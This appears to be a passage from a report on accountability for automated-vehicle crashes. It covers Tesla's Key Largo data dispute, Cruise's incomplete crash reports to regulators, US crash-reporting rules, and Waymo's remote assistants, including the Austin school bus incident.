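4. At a hearing in May 2024, Tesla told the court that it had no more log data than it had already produced.
5. In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the two units from the Highway Patrol. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. The plaintiffs' consultant, a hacker known online as greentheonly, objected that this could destroy evidence.
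6. In October 2024 he opened a forensic copy of the computer's contents in a Starbucks near Miami airport. Within minutes he found key data marked for deletion and the confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot.
7. Tesla then acknowledged that the snapshot had been on its servers all along.

The hacker used the recovered files to make an augmented video, which the plaintiffs showed to the jury. In the video, the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian at about 116 feet, and it plans a path straight through the parked Tahoe. At 62 mph, the car would cover those distances in 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. The plaintiffs also said that separate log data, which Tesla had held back, showed the radar detecting the Tahoe from more than 350 feet, or nearly four seconds away.

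A warning at 170 feet would probably have come too late for a driver with his head down to stop the car. Automatic braking at that distance would have slowed the car to about 22 mph before impact, according to a rough calculation that assumes a dry road, a half-second delay and braking at 0.9 g. If the radar claim is correct, there was time for either a warning or automatic braking to work, although a radar echo from a stationary object does not alone show that the object is in the car's path.

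Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, told the jury that the snapshot was "amazingly helpful" to Tesla because it proved that an attentive driver would have had time to react. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Brett Schreiber, used the same video to argue that the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. Both arguments fit the data. But McGee had already admitted to a clear view from 1,000 feet, which established that he had time to react, so the snapshot mostly added information about the car.

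### Whether Tesla hid the file

Tesla said its system normally indexes each snapshot under one identifier for the car's Autopilot computer and another for the trip, and that its staff searched for both, found neither and concluded that the upload had never happened. The company said it had no reason to try the hacker's "unconventional and untested" recovery methods and had never encountered such circumstances before. Smith told the Post that Tesla had been "clumsy" but had done nothing improper.

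The plaintiffs thought too many things had gone wrong with the data for it to be an accident. A Tesla software engineer and manager testified that someone at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in its central database, but Tesla later said the data had been there throughout. The service technician swore that he had never powered on the Autopilot computer. Tesla withdrew that account after finding evidence against it, and acknowledged that the computer had transmitted data at the time of the police visit.

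Bloom decided that Tesla had been negligent but not dishonest. She saw several points at which it could have searched more carefully, but was not persuaded that it had "willfully withheld information" or deliberately tried to destroy evidence. She refused the plaintiffs' request to rule against Tesla on the whole case or on whether the car was defective, and instead ordered Tesla to pay their costs of recovering and testing the data. Her finding does not fully clear Tesla, because the standard for proving bad faith is very high and she also found that the delay had not harmed the plaintiffs' case, since they had the file months before trial.

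The data was available only because the Highway Patrol had kept the parts for five years and the plaintiffs found someone who could read them. Whether a search is careless or dishonest, anyone trying to establish what happened in a crash lacks the data until somebody finds the file.

The dispute may also have influenced the jury. Bloom ruled that Tesla's handling of the data was irrelevant to punitive damages, but she let the plaintiffs' lawyers argue in closing that it showed Tesla knew its system was defective. According to Tesla's motion, which calls the subject irrelevant and prejudicial, Cummings later told the press that the jury had understood the punitive damages as a response to a cover-up. Cummings was not on the jury, so this is weak evidence of what jurors thought. Still, the $200 million in punitive damages may not reflect how jurors would judge Autopilot's design alone.

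### Crashes that Tesla did not learn of

In the Key Largo crash, the car uploaded its data to Tesla, but the search for that data failed. The US road-safety regulator found, in the Autopilot investigation it closed in April 2024, that Tesla receives no data from many other crashes.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) explains why. Tesla's cars send crash data over the mobile network, so Tesla may not receive data from even a severe crash if the car is out of coverage or the crash breaks its antenna. Even when the connection works, Tesla largely receives data only for crashes that fire an airbag or another explosive safety device, such as a seat-belt tensioner. Airbags deployed in only 18% of the crashes that US police reported in 2021. The investigators found crashes with Autopilot engaged that Tesla had not been notified of through telemetry.

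The 18% figure covers all makes of car and leaves out crashes that fire only a seat-belt tensioner, so the share of Autopilot crashes that Tesla misses may not be exactly 82%. It still means that Tesla's published crash rates, which typically count miles driven per such deployment, exclude most of the crashes that police record. Tesla probably knew of a larger share of its crashes than most of the other manufacturers that NHTSA questioned, because they relied mainly on customers to report a crash.

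NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use, and it set aside 131 as indeterminate. For the 510 most recent crashes, it relied mainly on Tesla's own narratives in the crash reports that manufacturers must file, and it had video and logs for only some. The public can read these reports only in redacted form.

The data were good enough to show that McGee was an extreme case of a common failure. In 211 of the crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 14 people died. Investigators could work out how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of these crashes, and in 59 of those it had been visible for at least five seconds. In 82% of the 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. Many of these drivers had passed Tesla's attention checks.

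NHTSA attributed the pattern partly to design. It called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks on drivers with few limits on where and how they could use Autopilot. Autopilot resisted manual steering and switched off its lane-keeping if the driver persisted. In the other systems NHTSA tested, lane-keeping resumed by itself. Autopilot's behavior resembles the traded control that did worse in the Delft simulator. In its closing summary, NHTSA described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the system could do. In December 2023, Tesla had recalled all its cars with Autopilot to strengthen the controls. NHTSA opened a second investigation, into whether the recall was adequate, and noted 20 crashes in recalled cars.

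### Requests for standard data since 2017

The NTSB saw the problem with crash data when it investigated the 2016 truck crash. In 2017 it asked the US Department of Transportation to define the data that cars with automated controls should record, and asked NHTSA to use that definition as a benchmark for new vehicles. According to an NTSB document hosted by autoevolution, the data were meant to show whether the automation or the driver was in control, and how often and for how long each acted. The NTSB also asked for a standard reporting format that manufacturers would have to use.

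The government declined to require any of this for the time being. NHTSA (2018) favoured "voluntary compliance until industry consensus on standard data elements can be established", and asked the NTSB to classify that as an acceptable response. Waiting was defensible because manufacturers were still designing these systems and an early standard might have specified the wrong data. But NHTSA set no deadline for agreement, and the companies that had to agree would also bear the cost.

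The NTSB had also asked Tesla and five other manufacturers for two safeguards that were at issue in Key Largo: restricting driver assistance to the conditions it was designed for, and monitoring drivers better. Tesla did not respond. The Board also repeated its request that NHTSA verify such restrictions. NHTSA (2020) replied that it had considered the matter, and Tesla later argued in court that the agency had ultimately rejected the Board's recommendations.

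The NTSB (2026) was still making its requests nine years after the first ones, in a report on two fatal 2024 crashes involving Ford's hands-free BlueCruise system. It criticised the lack of any federal requirement to record data on partial automation, and manufacturers' inadequate awareness of crashes. It called for requirements for crash data recording and automatic crash notification. Notification would alert manufacturers to crashes they would otherwise not learn about, and the recorded data would help investigators reconstruct the crashes that manufacturers do know about.

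Neither would necessarily help a bereaved family. The 2017 request was for data to be "readily available" to, at a minimum, the NTSB and NHTSA, and most crashes never receive a federal investigation. Owners and police can read some data without Tesla's help, because a separate federal rule requires manufacturers that install an event data recorder to make a tool for reading it commercially available. In a case like McGee's, the recorder could show his speed and his use of the accelerator in the last few seconds, but not that the car had detected a pedestrian.

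Outsiders may now find it harder to get the more detailed record than the plaintiffs did. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has been tightening access to crash data and that he could not extract the file if the same crash happened today. He is one specialist with a stake in the matter, but he did extract the file after the Key Largo crash.

### Whether the duty to supervise satisfies tracing

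Tesla's defence relied on the driver's legal duty. McGee testified that he knew he was responsible for driving safely with Autopilot on, and for responding to stop signs because the car would not. His testimony meets the part of the tracing condition that concerns responsibility about as clearly as any driver's could.

McGee's understanding of the system was worse. He thought the car would stop for a parked vehicle, and he blamed a malfunction when it didn't. Tesla says he never read the owner's manual. Since the condition requires only that a person be "in the position to understand", Tesla could argue that a manual on the touchscreen was enough. But Bloom thought a jury might find Autopilot's risks hard to extract from that manual. The manual also warned against using Autosteer on roads like Card Sound Road, but McGee had learned from experience that the car allowed it. Some drivers in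 the Delft interviews also understood their duty better than they understood the system.

McGee is still to blame. Despite his mistaken belief about parked cars, he knew that the car would not stop at the junction, so he had reason enough to keep his eyes on the road. There is therefore no culpability gap here, and the jury's decision to assign him 67% of the fault seems fair or even lenient. But his duty to watch the road did little to prevent the crash. He had the same duty on each of the 23 occasions when Autopilot locked him out for inattention, and each time he could resume using it almost at once.

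The parties agreed that McGee was better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash in the last five seconds. Tesla was arguably better placed to prevent it over the previous three months, because its system had recorded his inattention and its engineers could have made a strikeout last longer or kept Autopilot off rural roads. The law requires Level 2 drivers to supervise the car whether or not they understand what it will fail to do, but this duty satisfies tracing only if they can understand that.

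Someone at Tesla might have met the condition instead. The verdict doesn't establish whether anyone did, because the jury found a company liable, and the design claim concerned the product's safety rather than what any employee knew. Identifying such a person would require other evidence, starting with who decided to allow Autopilot on two-lane roads after the NTSB's 2017 recommendation, and whether that person learned how often drivers like McGee were clearing their strikeouts.

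## The Cruise crash and crash reporting in the United States

Tesla was slow to find its Key Largo data, but Cruise, a robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors, had a full video of its worst crash within five hours. By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees had heard that the car had dragged a pedestrian. Cruise still left this out of its first two written reports to NHTSA.

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car hit the woman, stopped, and then drove forward about 20 feet with her underneath. Most of what is known comes from documents that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator: an investigation of the company's conduct by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, and a technical analysis by the engineering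 consultancy Exponent. Quinn Emanuel's clients were Cruise and General Motors, and Cruise hired Exponent.

### Why the car moved again

Exponent reconstructed the crash from the car's cameras, sensors and logs.

| Seconds from impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at about 22 mph; the Cruise car is in the next lane at about 18 mph |
| −1.2 | She separates from the Nissan |
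| −0.8 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.3 | The software classifies her correctly for the last time |
| −0.25 | The car starts to brake and steer right |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.2 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.8 | The car stops for less than a tenth of a second, then moves off |
| 3.8 | Traction control activates because her body is resisting the car's movement |
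| 5.8 | The software detects that one wheel is turning differently from the others and orders an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, having reached 7.7 mph |

The first impact was probably unavoidable. To miss the pedestrian, the Cruise car would have had to start braking 0.78 seconds before impact, just as she landed in its lane. Exponent thinks a reasonable human driver would have hit her too. If the car had braked slightly after that point, but sooner than it did, the impact might have been less severe, though Exponent did not calculate by how much.

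The second movement had a different cause. After a collision, Cruise's software estimated how serious it was, partly from which side of the car had been hit, and responded accordingly. To locate the impact, it used the tracked position of the object just before contact. The woman was lying face down, hidden from the lidar except for one leg that was bent up and out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car, recorded a side impact and pulled the car over instead of making an emergency stop.

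The car was already in the outermost lane, so it should not have had to move to pull over. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not treat the car's position as a place to stop.

The main error in the Cruise crash was that the software classified a frontal collision as a side impact. The software also lost its classification of the woman but, unlike in Tempe, unstable classification was not the problem. It made no difference to what the car did after hitting her, because by then the software treated everything except vehicles and other large objects as a vulnerable person.

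Pulling over usually makes sense because a car stopped in a traffic lane endangers other people. Here there was a stronger reason to stay still, because the car had hit something and nobody had yet checked what it was. Exponent thinks any attentive driver would have recognised this. A side camera captured the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software never classified or tracked them after the impact. Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults, so apart from the map error the car behaved as its designers had programmed it to.

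Cruise recalled 950 driving systems in November 2023 because the same thing could happen if a car hit another pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path. The recall is good evidence that the car failed the tracking condition, since it concerns how the cars would behave in other crashes too. The evidence about the cause is less independent because Exponent relied on data and explanations from Cruise. Large parts of the published version of its analysis are also blacked out.

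### What Cruise knew by the next morning

A contractor at the scene saw blood and skin two to three car lengths from where the car had stopped, and photographed the trail. Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that any Cruise employee learned of this that night. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with news reports that blamed the company's car and did not mention the Nissan.

At 3:45 a.m. Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, posted a message in a chat channel of 77 employees. He had worked out from technical data that the vehicle had moved one or two car lengths, probably with the woman trapped underneath. Staff discussed this at a 6 a.m. meeting of more than 100 people, and senior leaders discussed it at 6:45.

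The leaders decided not to correct what Cruise had told the press. One employee wrote that the leaders were leaning towards "not sharing unless we're backed into a corner". Well into the afternoon, communications staff were still telling reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian" and showing them a video that ended at about the moment of impact.

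At 12:40 p.m. engineers showed the leaders a chart of the second movement. The engineering and safety teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and Gil West, the chief operating officer, decided that the data did not justify grounding the cars, given their overall safety record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case".

From that point, two people with authority over the whole fleet knew that a Cruise car could drag someone, and they chose to keep the cars running. This comes closer to meeting the tracing condition than anything the NTSB found at Uber. But the condition also requires such people to understand that others may hold them to account, and that morning Cruise's leaders had decided not to give the public the facts it would need to hold them to account.

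### What each authority saw

With officials, Cruise's staff planned instead to play the full 45-second video, which showed the dragging, and let it "speak for itself". They would explain the second movement only if someone asked.

| Authority | First briefing on 3 October | When it got the full video |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office | 9:05 a.m.: Cruise plays the full video over a poor connection and does not mention the dragging | It made no further request |
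| NHTSA | 10:30 a.m.: the video keeps cutting out, and Cruise does not mention the dragging | 1:40 p.m. the same day |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars | 11:30 a.m.: the two sides disagree about which video Cruise played; Cruise does not mention the dragging | 13 October |
| California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger services | About 12:30 p.m.: Cruise describes the crash by phone without the second movement | 19 October |
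| City transport agency, police and fire department | 3:30 p.m.: the full video plays properly, and Cruise confirms the movement when asked | At the briefing |

While Cruise's staff prepared for the NHTSA meeting, a company lawyer called the dragging the "Biggest issue candidly", according to a colleague's notes. But Wood's home internet connection kept failing during the meeting, and at least two participants recalled that he paused the video after the impact to take questions and never restarted it. An NHTSA official thanked Cruise with the words "Video worth 1000 words".

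The video played properly at the meeting with the city agencies. Officials asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it, and had Wood replay the video as many as half a dozen times. Two of the Cruise employees present had never seen it before, and one described the second movement as a "jolt of lightning". The video showed this movement clearly enough, but the other authorities depended on Cruise to show them that part or tell them about it.

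Nobody has established what the DMV saw. Its officials said the video they watched ended when the car first stopped, and one Cruise employee at the meeting agreed. Several others remembered playing the full video. A forensic check of Wood's computer was inconclusive. Quinn Emanuel thinks Cruise probably played or tried to play the full video, but considers the question irrelevant because nobody at Cruise told the DMV that the car had dragged the woman. Two interviewees had heard second-hand that a colleague left the meeting relieved that the officials hadn't noticed the dragging.

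The public learned of the dragging on 6 October, when Forbes quoted Aaron Peskin, president of the city's Board of Supervisors. Cruise had declined to answer the magazine's questions. The DMV said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing the cars' behaviour around pedestrians and Cruise's failure to disclose the second movement. Cruise stopped driverless operations in its other cities a few days later.

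### The reports that left out the dragging

The failed internet connection cannot explain the omissions in Cruise's written reports. NHTSA required a description of "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details" within a day. Cruise had a paralegal write it, who said he did not know about the dragging. He sent his draft for approval to colleagues, including two lawyers who had been at the NHTSA meeting that morning. Someone changed "launching the pedestrian" to "deflecting the pedestrian", but nobody discussed adding the dragging. Cruise filed the report at 2:37 p.m., about an hour after sending NHTSA the video.

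A second report was due after ten days. The paralegal asked colleagues whether there was any news about the crash or the woman. One replied "Unfortunately no", meaning only that he had heard nothing about her condition. The paralegal took this as an answer to both questions and reported that there were no updates. Nobody reviewed that report before he filed it. Cruise finally described the second movement to NHTSA in writing in early November, after General Motors pressed it to do so.

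Cruise's employees together knew all the facts, but the person writing the report did not. This is a small example of the problem with adding up what different employees know to satisfy the tracing condition. The writer's incomplete knowledge does not excuse the lawyers, who knew about the dragging and saw the draft. One of them later wrote, in a proposed answer for staff, that the purpose of the report was to notify NHTSA that a crash had occurred. Quinn Emanuel found this hard to reconcile with the plain words of the requirement.

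California's rules left another gap. The DMV's crash form has space for a narrative, but Cruise understood the form to apply only to cars operating under a testing permit. Cruise did not file one for this crash because the car had a deployment permit. On that reading, a company had to explain less to the DMV about a crash once its cars were carrying the public commercially.

### Penalties for the reporting

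NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million civil penalty on Cruise in a consent order, a settlement with binding conditions. Cruise reviewed its earlier crash reports and amended four of them to add missing details about what its automation had done, according to the order. It also had to meet with the agency every quarter for two years, with a possible third, as Motor Authority (2024) reported.

The CPUC accused Cruise of withholding information for 15 days and misleading the public about it. Cruise offered to pay $75,000, and the two later settled, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.

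In November 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $500,000 to resolve a federal criminal charge. The charge was providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence NHTSA's investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The deferred prosecution agreement runs for three years (Claims Journal, 2024) and also requires Cruise to cooperate with investigators and send prosecutors annual reports. Officials cited the company's prompt internal investigation and its offer to cooperate, Courthouse News reported in *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution*.

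In January 2024 Quinn Emanuel concluded from its investigation that the evidence so far did not establish that anyone at Cruise had intended to mislead regulators. The firm blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude. Ten months later, however, Cruise accepted responsibility for an offence that requires intent.

Neither account is decisive. The law firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people, but it was working for the companies and did not interview any regulators. A company may accept a charge to avoid a trial. Cruise planned to play the full video and sent it to NHTSA within hours, which is evidence against a scheme to hide the dragging from the agency. The written reports, which were the subject of the criminal charge, are much harder to defend.

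Cruise's car had no driver to charge. Unlike in Tempe, prosecutors charged the company, but for its report on the crash rather than for the crash itself. The charge was not based on the engineers' assumptions about side impacts or the decision to keep the fleet running on 3 October.

### Which crashes companies must report

Cruise broke NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in 2021. The current version is the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). It binds only the companies NHTSA serves it on, including carmakers, truck makers, robotaxi operators, and suppliers of software and chips. Car owners have no duty to report under it.

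| Result of the crash | Vehicle with an ADS | Vehicle with Level 2 assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital for treatment | Five days | Five days |
| A vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Five days | Five days |
| An airbag deploys | Five days | Five days |
| A vehicle has to be towed away | Five days | No report |
| Only property damage, probably above $1,000 | Monthly | No report |
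| Only property damage of $1,000 or less | Monthly, if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report |

A crash counts if the automation was on at any time from 30 seconds before it began until it ended. This prevents a company from leaving out a crash because the system switched itself off just before impact, as Autopilot did in Key Largo. The automated vehicle does not have to have touched anything, as long as it contributed to the crash or someone alleges that it did.

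The five days start when the company receives notice of the crash from any source, including a customer's complaint, a news report or a lawsuit, even if it has not checked the facts. The rule still doesn't cover crashes that nobody tells the company about, and NHTSA found in its Autopilot investigation that there can be many of these.

On the form, the company states whether the automation was engaged, which version it was, and whether the vehicle was inside its operational design domain. The company also reports the severity of any injuries, the damage to the vehicle, the vehicle's movement before the crash, and what data are available, and gives a narrative of what happened. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully faces a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. Cruise's first report was incomplete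 for 31 days, which at that rate could bring a penalty of up to about $864,000.

The order covers crashes only. When NHTSA opened an investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians, it listed four incidents. Cruise had reported two of them, and the agency's only source for the other two was social media.

### What the 2025 amendment changed

NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023), which was in force at the time of the Cruise crash, allowed companies one day to first report a serious crash and required an update after ten. The new version, which took effect on 16 June 2025, allows five days and requires an update only if the company receives materially new or different information about one of nine items, including the narrative. That update is due by the middle of the next month.

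Some had speculated that the new administration would repeal the order altogether, according to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. Sidley concluded that the amendment keeps the order's basic structure but "significantly eases" some of the duties.

A longer deadline makes sense if it produces more complete reports, because a company may not know much on the first day. But Cruise did know what had happened, and its reports were still wrong 17 hours after the crash and again a week later, so extra time would probably not have helped. The new rule on updates might have made things slightly worse, because a fact that a company already knew and left out isn't obviously "new" and might not trigger an update. The order does say that a company should contact NHTSA as soon as possible when it finds an error, and an incomplete report is still a violation.

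The $1,000 threshold removes many trivial cases. Before the amendment, operators of automated vehicles had to report every crash, however minor. Waymo, Cruise's largest competitor in San Francisco, had reported that 55% of its crashes in its first million driverless miles happened while its car was stationary. NHTSA learns little about the automation from a report that another driver gently bumped a parked robotaxi. However, the change means that crash totals from before and after June 2025 are not directly comparable.

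The order's basic structure has not changed since then. In 2026 NHTSA filed the paperwork to continue collecting the reports, and a NHTSA notice described the 2025 changes as reducing burdens and gathering useful information more efficiently. The agency is also correcting old reports in which some companies classified Level 2 systems as automated driving systems, or the reverse, according to its crash data page. This error is serious because it misstates who was supposed to be driving.

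### What companies may keep from the public

NHTSA publishes most of each report, on the grounds that police reports and public databases already contain similar information about ordinary crashes. A company may ask the agency to withhold three items as confidential business information: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was inside its operational design domain, and the narrative.

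These items are important for judging human control. The version can show whether the company had already fixed a known weakness. The operational design domain can show whether the company let people use the system where it was not designed to work, which was a central issue in Key Largo. Cruise should have described the dragging in the narrative. If Cruise had also withheld the narrative from the public, nobody outside NHTSA could have compared it with the news reports and noticed the omission.

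To request confidentiality, a company must bracket the specific words in the narrative that it considers confidential and send NHTSA a letter justifying the request, a certificate, and two versions of the report. The agency asks for "narrowly tailored" requests and may refuse them.

How much companies disclose about crashes varies among them and over time. Tesla's crash narratives are public only in redacted form. Cruise published Exponent's analysis but removed the technical detail, including much of the explanation of how its software ranks collisions and chooses where to stop.

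The CPUC also regulates human-driven ride-hailing companies such as Uber and Lyft. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, cite an assessment by San Francisco's county transportation authority that Uber's 2020 filing was 99.99% complete and Lyft's was 30% complete. The next year, both companies withheld much of their trip data as confidential, and both filings were about 30% complete.

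The companies have a legitimate interest in secrecy, because a detailed account of how a car responded to an unusual hazard could reveal to competitors how its software works. Federal law protects confidential business information for that reason. But Cruise's own publication weakens the case for withholding whole narratives, because it explained what had happened without disclosing the design of the software. The redacted analysis still shows that the software recorded a side impact, that the map was wrong and that the car dragged a woman for 20 feet.

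Withheld data also make it harder to test the companies' safety claims. Chen and Shladover wanted to compare driverless cars with human drivers in San Francisco, but because of the gaps they had only Uber's figures for 2020. They found that Waymo's driverless cars had fewer crashes per million miles than Uber's drivers, and Cruise's had more. Cruise had advertised 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers, using a baseline that Chen and Shladover think may have overstated how often humans crash.

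Their own comparison is also uncertain. They warn that the samples were too small to show whether the automated cars were safer, and human drivers may not report minor bumps. They could challenge Cruise's figure only because California collects mileage data. The federal order does not collect it, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the order's data alone.

### Federal law at the end of 2026

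NHTSA does not issue permits for automated vehicles. Chen and Shladover noted in 2024 that no federal safety standard covered how an automated driving system should drive, so states such as California used permits to fill the gap. Federal law does require manufacturers to recall vehicles with safety defects, and the Standing General Order is mainly meant to help NHTSA find those defects.

The order runs for three years from April 2025. NHTSA issued it under existing powers and has amended it three times, so it can change the reporting duties again without a vote in Congress. Legislation could make those duties harder to change, but the relevant bills are still pending. The order requires companies to report what they know about a crash but leaves what a vehicle must record to separate recorder rules.

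NHTSA is rewriting its voluntary guidance on automated driving. It opened a docket for public comments on 31 July 2026 and plans to keep it open until 31 July 2027, possibly longer, according to an NHTSA paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. The agency intends to publish draft chapters one at a time and then combine them. Possible chapters include one on data monitoring, capture, reporting and governance, and others on safety cases, remote assistance and behaviour after a crash.

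The proposal on data is so far a topic for comment and does not yet specify what cars should record or companies should hand over. A good chapter could still address both of Cruise's failures by recommending that a car stay still after an impact it cannot identify, and that a company send investigators the whole recording with a written account of what it shows. But the guidance is voluntary, so a company would face no penalty for ignoring this advice.

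## Remote assistants for driverless taxis

Nobody inside a driverless taxi has the job of driving it, and between trips the car may be empty. The people who can influence it on the road work in offices, sometimes in another country. If any human controls the car from moment to moment, it must be one of them, although the companies that run the taxis mostly insist that these staff only give advice.

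### Four kinds of remote support

According to GlobalAutoRegs, in October 2026 the United Kingdom gave the UN working group on automated driving a paper that sorts the many terms in use into four categories.

| Type | What the remote person does | Who performs the dynamic driving task | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote termination | Disables automated driving until someone rescinds the order | Not the automated system, once it is off | An operator grounds a fleet after finding a fault |
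| Remote fleet management | Observes vehicles | The automated system | Zoox staff monitor the company's robotaxis |
| Remote assistance | Supplies information or advice | The automated system | A Waymo assistant identifies an object for a car |
| Remote driving | Drives | The remote person | A Tesla operator moves a stuck car |

The distinction between assistance and driving matters most, because a remote driver has a driver's duties and needs a driver's view of the road. The Law Commission's *Advice to Government on Remote Driving* (2023), written for the British government, lists lost connections, poor awareness of the surroundings and a feeling of detachment among the dangers of remote driving. The British standards body BSI (2023) excludes any immediate safety-critical intervention from its definition of remote assistance.

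Some companies' staff work in more than one category. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote workers. Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's specialists cannot drive its trucks remotely. Tesla replied that its operators may take direct control as a last resort, at no more than 10 mph. Zoox's staff both monitor its fleet and advise individual cars.

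Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, told Markey that it has never used remote driving. Its assistants do have a tool that can prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles. The tool leaves less to the automated system than ordinary advice does, so it is hard to classify under the UK's scheme. As of February, nobody had used it outside training.

### How a Waymo car gets an answer

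Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, described the process in the company's reply to Markey.

1. The car's software encounters an ambiguous situation and sends a request. It may do this even when it could proceed confidently.
2. Waymo assigns the request to a free assistant with a certificate for that type of task. Assistants do not watch particular cars.
3. The assistant reviews the situation and responds. The simplest tasks are checks on whether the cabin is clean or occupied, and the harder ones include suggesting a path around an obstacle.
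4. Meanwhile the software remains in charge of the car and keeps working on the question. In the vast majority of cases it finds its own answer first.
5. If the assistant's answer arrives in time, the software uses or rejects it, and the assistant returns to the pool.

McNamara gives an example in which an assistant suggested a route, but the car waited until the road was clear because it had detected a cyclist who would soon be in the way.

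The letter does not describe what the assistant sees. Zoox told Markey that its staff can see and hear what the vehicle's system can, and can also see the system's planned actions. What an assistant can see affects how good an answer can be. For example, a single still picture might be taken while a flashing light is off.

Waymo's reply and its blog post, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), give these figures for February 2026.

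| Item | Figure |
|---|---|
| Vehicles | About 3,000 |
| Paid rides | More than 400,000 a week |
| Assistants on duty | About 70 at any time |
| Locations | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, with about half the assistants in each country |
| Median one-way signal delay | 150 milliseconds for US centres, 250 for those abroad |
| Average time from request to answer | "A matter of seconds" |

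With 70 people on duty at any time, there is roughly one assistant for every 43 cars. Together they work 11,760 hours a week, or at most about 106 seconds per ride. The true average must be lower, since the 70 include staff who deal with collisions and the police. The cars covered about ten miles per ride, so people cannot have been secretly driving them most of the way.

The service has grown since then. By September it covered 13 metropolitan areas (Herger, 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*), and California alone had about 357,000 driverless Waymo rides a week (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). The staffing figure is now ten months old, so the number of cars per assistant may have changed.

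*Remote Back Seat Operators* (March 2026), a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, criticises Waymo for using assistants overseas, partly because signals take longer to arrive. But Waymo reports a median signal round trip of about half a second from the Philippines and 0.3 seconds within the United States. If an answer takes several seconds, most of that time goes on finding a free assistant and letting them look and respond. The distance adds little, although Waymo did not give the worst-case times that Markey had also requested.

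The report makes a stronger case about frequency. None of the seven companies would disclose how often assistants intervene. Waymo called its figures confidential and argued that the number of requests means little because the software resolves most of them without help. That is a fair objection to counting requests, but it does not apply to the other number Markey asked for, the share of sessions in which a human changed the car's plan.

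### The school bus in Austin

In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating how Waymo's cars behave around school buses, after a news report that one had passed a stopped bus in Atlanta (NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025)). Waymo finished updating the software on 17 November and decided on a formal recall two weeks later. In the recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company listed 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

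On 12 January 2026, an automated vehicle again passed a school bus that was loading students in Austin, Texas, and this time a remote assistant was involved, according to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

Just before 8 a.m., a school bus stopped on a four-lane street to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by, and an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still extended. The car behind it followed, and nobody was hurt.

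Five human drivers broke the same law within moments, so the Waymo car's conduct was not unusual for that street. But the car at first responded to the right reason, the safety of children near the bus, and stopped doing so only after a person became involved.

Markey's report presents the incident as evidence against the companies' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice. That assurance is probably more reliable when an assistant suggests a path, because the car can check the path against what its sensors detect, as it did with the cyclist. When the assistant answers a question that the software sent because it was unsure, the software has much less to check the answer against. Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, had told a Senate committee in February that human guidance is "just one additional input", as The Blaze reported. In Austin that input appears to have been decisive,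 though the NTSB has not determined the cause, and the car might have moved off anyway.

Other possibilities raised in the report are that the assistant lacked a US driving licence or saw an outdated picture because of a slow connection. The assistant was in Michigan, so the concerns about overseas staff do not apply. A delay of a few seconds would not easily explain the mistake either, because the bus's arms were still out when the car moved. A poor view, haste or a misread question seems more likely. The question combined two questions, so "No" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off.

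The incidents continued, and the NTSB looked into another on 25 March (Talk1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*, 2026). In November NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026) to examine whether the software fix was adequate. NHTSA wrote that most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026). Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

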